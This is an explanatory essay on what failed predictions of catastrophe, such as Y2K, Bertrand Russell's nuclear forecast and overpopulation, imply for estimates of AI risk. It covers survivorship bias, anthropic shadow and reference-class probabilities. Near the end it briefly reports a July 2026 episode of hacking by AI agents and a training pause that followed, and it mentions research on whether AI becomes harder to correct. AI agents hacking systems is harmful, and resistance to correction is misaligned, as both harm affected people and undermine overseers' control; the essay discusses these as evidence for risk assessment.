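The millennium bug may not have been a false alarm either. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade repairing them. Some countries that did little reportedly had few problems too, which suggests that less work might have been enough. But those countries may have had fewer old computers and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Engineers could test for the bug by setting a computer's clock to the last second of 1999, whereas nobody has a comparably simple test or an agreed repair for dangerous AI.

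### What can survivors learn from survival?

*Memetic Judo #1* points out that humanity can go extinct only once, so the record of extinction predictions suffers from survivorship bias. Suppose that on each of 1,000 planets, someone correctly gives extinction a 10 percent chance. About 100 planets lose everyone, and historians on the other 900 find that no predicted extinction has ever happened, even though every estimate was correct.

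Some people conclude that survival is therefore no evidence about how dangerous the past was. Others claim only that the record makes the danger look smaller than it was, an effect known as *anthropic shadow*. Critics reply that survival is still more likely if the danger was small. Suppose that 500 planets face a 5 percent risk of extinction each year and another 500 face a risk of 0.1 percent. After 50 years, about 38 of the dangerous planets still have people, compared with 476 of the safer ones. Survivors who don't know which kind of planet they live on should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it is a dangerous one from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

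There is only one Earth, but the philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example makes the same point about a single case. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have noticed a hit, but he should still suspect they missed on purpose. A defender of anthropic shadow can answer that the prisoner was alive before the shots, whereas someone born in 2000 was not alive during the Cold War. But that person can learn everything an older neighbour knows about the period, and it would be odd for the two to draw different conclusions from the same facts.

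The critics have the better argument, so survival counts against high estimates of past danger. But the fact that no predicted extinction has happened is only weak evidence against cautious forecasts. If people had correctly given a 1 percent chance to each of twenty independent dangers, there would have been an 82 percent chance that none of them happened. Survival is stronger evidence against a confident forecast with a date, such as a 90 percent chance of extinction by a year that has now passed.

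Survivors can also count smaller disasters. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions would have lived to record it, so anthropic shadow does not excuse his failed forecast. Survivors can also record near misses, such as the one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the false alarm. UnHerd (2021) suggests that his judgement may be one reason there was no nuclear war.

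### Bertrand Russell's forecast of nuclear war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something "quite unforeseeable" occurred, one of three things would happen before the end of the twentieth century:

- human life would end;
- people would return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population;
- a single world government would control all the major weapons.

None of them happened. People sometimes date this forecast to 1961, but UnHerd traces it to an essay of 1950.

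Russell gave his reasons in more detail in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). American radar had mistaken flights of wild birds, and once the Moon, for Soviet missiles, and bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. He thought that such a mistake was unlikely to start a war in any given month but almost certain to do so eventually if both sides kept the policy of instant retaliation. If the chance of war is p each year, the chance of avoiding it for n years is

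(1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of war is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war for 50 years is 61 percent. If the risk is 5 percent a year, that chance falls to 8 percent.

This reasoning is valid only if the danger persists. If the yearly risk of war starts at 2 percent and halves every decade, the chance of avoiding war forever is about 67 percent. Russell assumed that only a world authority could remove the danger, so he overlooked the possibility of rival countries reducing it enough by themselves.

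In *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, Curnow (2002) reads Russell's 1961 book as a warning that catastrophic war was highly likely within ten years, and concludes that Russell was wrong. But in his chapter on long-term survival, Russell allowed that luck might protect people for ten or even a hundred years, and that longer-term warning has not failed yet. Russell's 1950 forecast has failed, although its exception for unforeseeable events gives his defenders some grounds to dispute this. A writer in UnHerd asks whether it was really unforeseeable that people would muddle through.

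In an online discussion, one person offered Russell's forecast as an example of an argument that sounded right but was false. Another objected that if Russell had been right, there might be nobody left to read it. The first replied that Russell had also allowed for two outcomes with survivors, a return to barbarism and a world government, and that neither had happened, so he was wrong. The objector accepted this but still thought that arguments like Russell's look worse than they are because only survivors can judge them.

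Russell forecast that extinction, barbarism or world government would come about. Suppose the real chances were 30 percent for extinction, 10 percent for barbarism, 40 percent for world government and 20 percent for none of these. His forecast then had an 80 percent chance of coming true. But civilized readers survive only in the last two cases, and within those the forecast has a 40 in 60, or 67 percent, chance of coming true. Survivorship therefore makes his argument look less reliable than it was, but the forecast was still wrong, because none of the three outcomes happened.

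### Which past warnings are comparable?

The fears on record about trains and electricity were much smaller than fears of human extinction. Some Victorian doctors suspected that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead wires after one electrocuted a lineman in 1889. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world", but these cases should be counted as fears about new technology, not as extinction warnings.

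In his section of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo proposes counting only disaster warnings that relevant experts widely supported. Of the four he lists, he considers the fear that population would outgrow the food supply false, and treats ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that action has prevented or greatly reduced.

The table shows how much the choice matters. It uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of another success as

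(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

so that a short run of failures does not produce a probability of zero. The 50 extinction predictions are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | What counts as a success | Successes | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 predictions of extinction | Everyone died | 0 | 2 percent |
| Petillo's four warnings | The full disaster happened | 0 | 17 percent |
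| Petillo's four warnings | The danger was real unless people acted | 3 | 67 percent |

The 2 percent estimate is the least trustworthy, because nobody could have recorded a success in that class. The 17 percent estimate is high mostly because there are so few cases. If Petillo had found 20 expert-backed warnings and none had led to the full disaster, the estimate would be about 5 percent.

The 67 percent is the chance that disaster will follow if nobody acts. The chance that it will actually happen is that figure multiplied by the chance that the response fails. By Petillo's count, people have so far prevented the full disaster in all three of the real cases, so Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of failure next time. The result is about 13 percent, close to the figure in the row above. So someone can believe both that AI is a real danger and that a catastrophe will probably not happen.

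Petillo listed his cases from memory, and his grades are debatable. Ozone loss did harm, but it is far from clear that it threatened human existence. Climate change and nuclear war could still turn out worse than he expects.

Another possible reference class is the past predictions of the people giving the warning. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, notes that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters who came out of the community that worries about AI, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their accuracy is a good reason to take their next forecasts of AI progress seriously, but it is weaker support for a claim about catastrophe. Matthews also picked forecasters whose judgement he already trusted.

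### What evidence should change the starting probability?

Evidence that is four times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong would raise a starting probability of 2 percent to about 7 percent, 17 percent to 44 percent, and 67 percent to 89 percent. After one such piece of evidence, the choice of reference class still matters a great deal. But five independent pieces this strong would raise all three probabilities above 95 percent, and five equally strong independent pieces against the warning would lower them all to about 0.2 percent or less.

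A persuasive argument may be much weaker evidence than it seems. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander recalls crackpot theories of ancient history, such as the idea that Venus had been a comet. He explains that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to you as true ones, finding an argument convincing should not change your mind. This applies to arguments that AI is safe as well as to warnings of catastrophe. Someone who can check an argument's individual steps has better evidence than someone who can judge only how the whole argument sounds.

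Testing those steps is more useful. Researchers can study whether AI systems become easier or harder to correct as they grow more capable, and whether safety methods that work on weak systems still work on stronger ones. They can also observe whether companies stop when they find a serious problem. The July 2026 hacking by AI agents and the pause in training that followed are evidence of this kind, regardless of whether earlier warnings about coffee or overpopulation were right.

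Past false alarms should not lower an estimate again if they were already used to choose its starting probability. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* shows how large such an adjustment can be. One forecaster's own model of the arguments gives a 42.22 percent chance of doom, but their estimate after taking everything into account is 17.42 percent. This reduction is equivalent to seeing evidence that is 3.5 times as likely if the warning is wrong as if it is right. The forecaster's previous method cut the estimate more than tenfold, which they now consider a mistake. The estimate is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because a different discount could change it severalfold.
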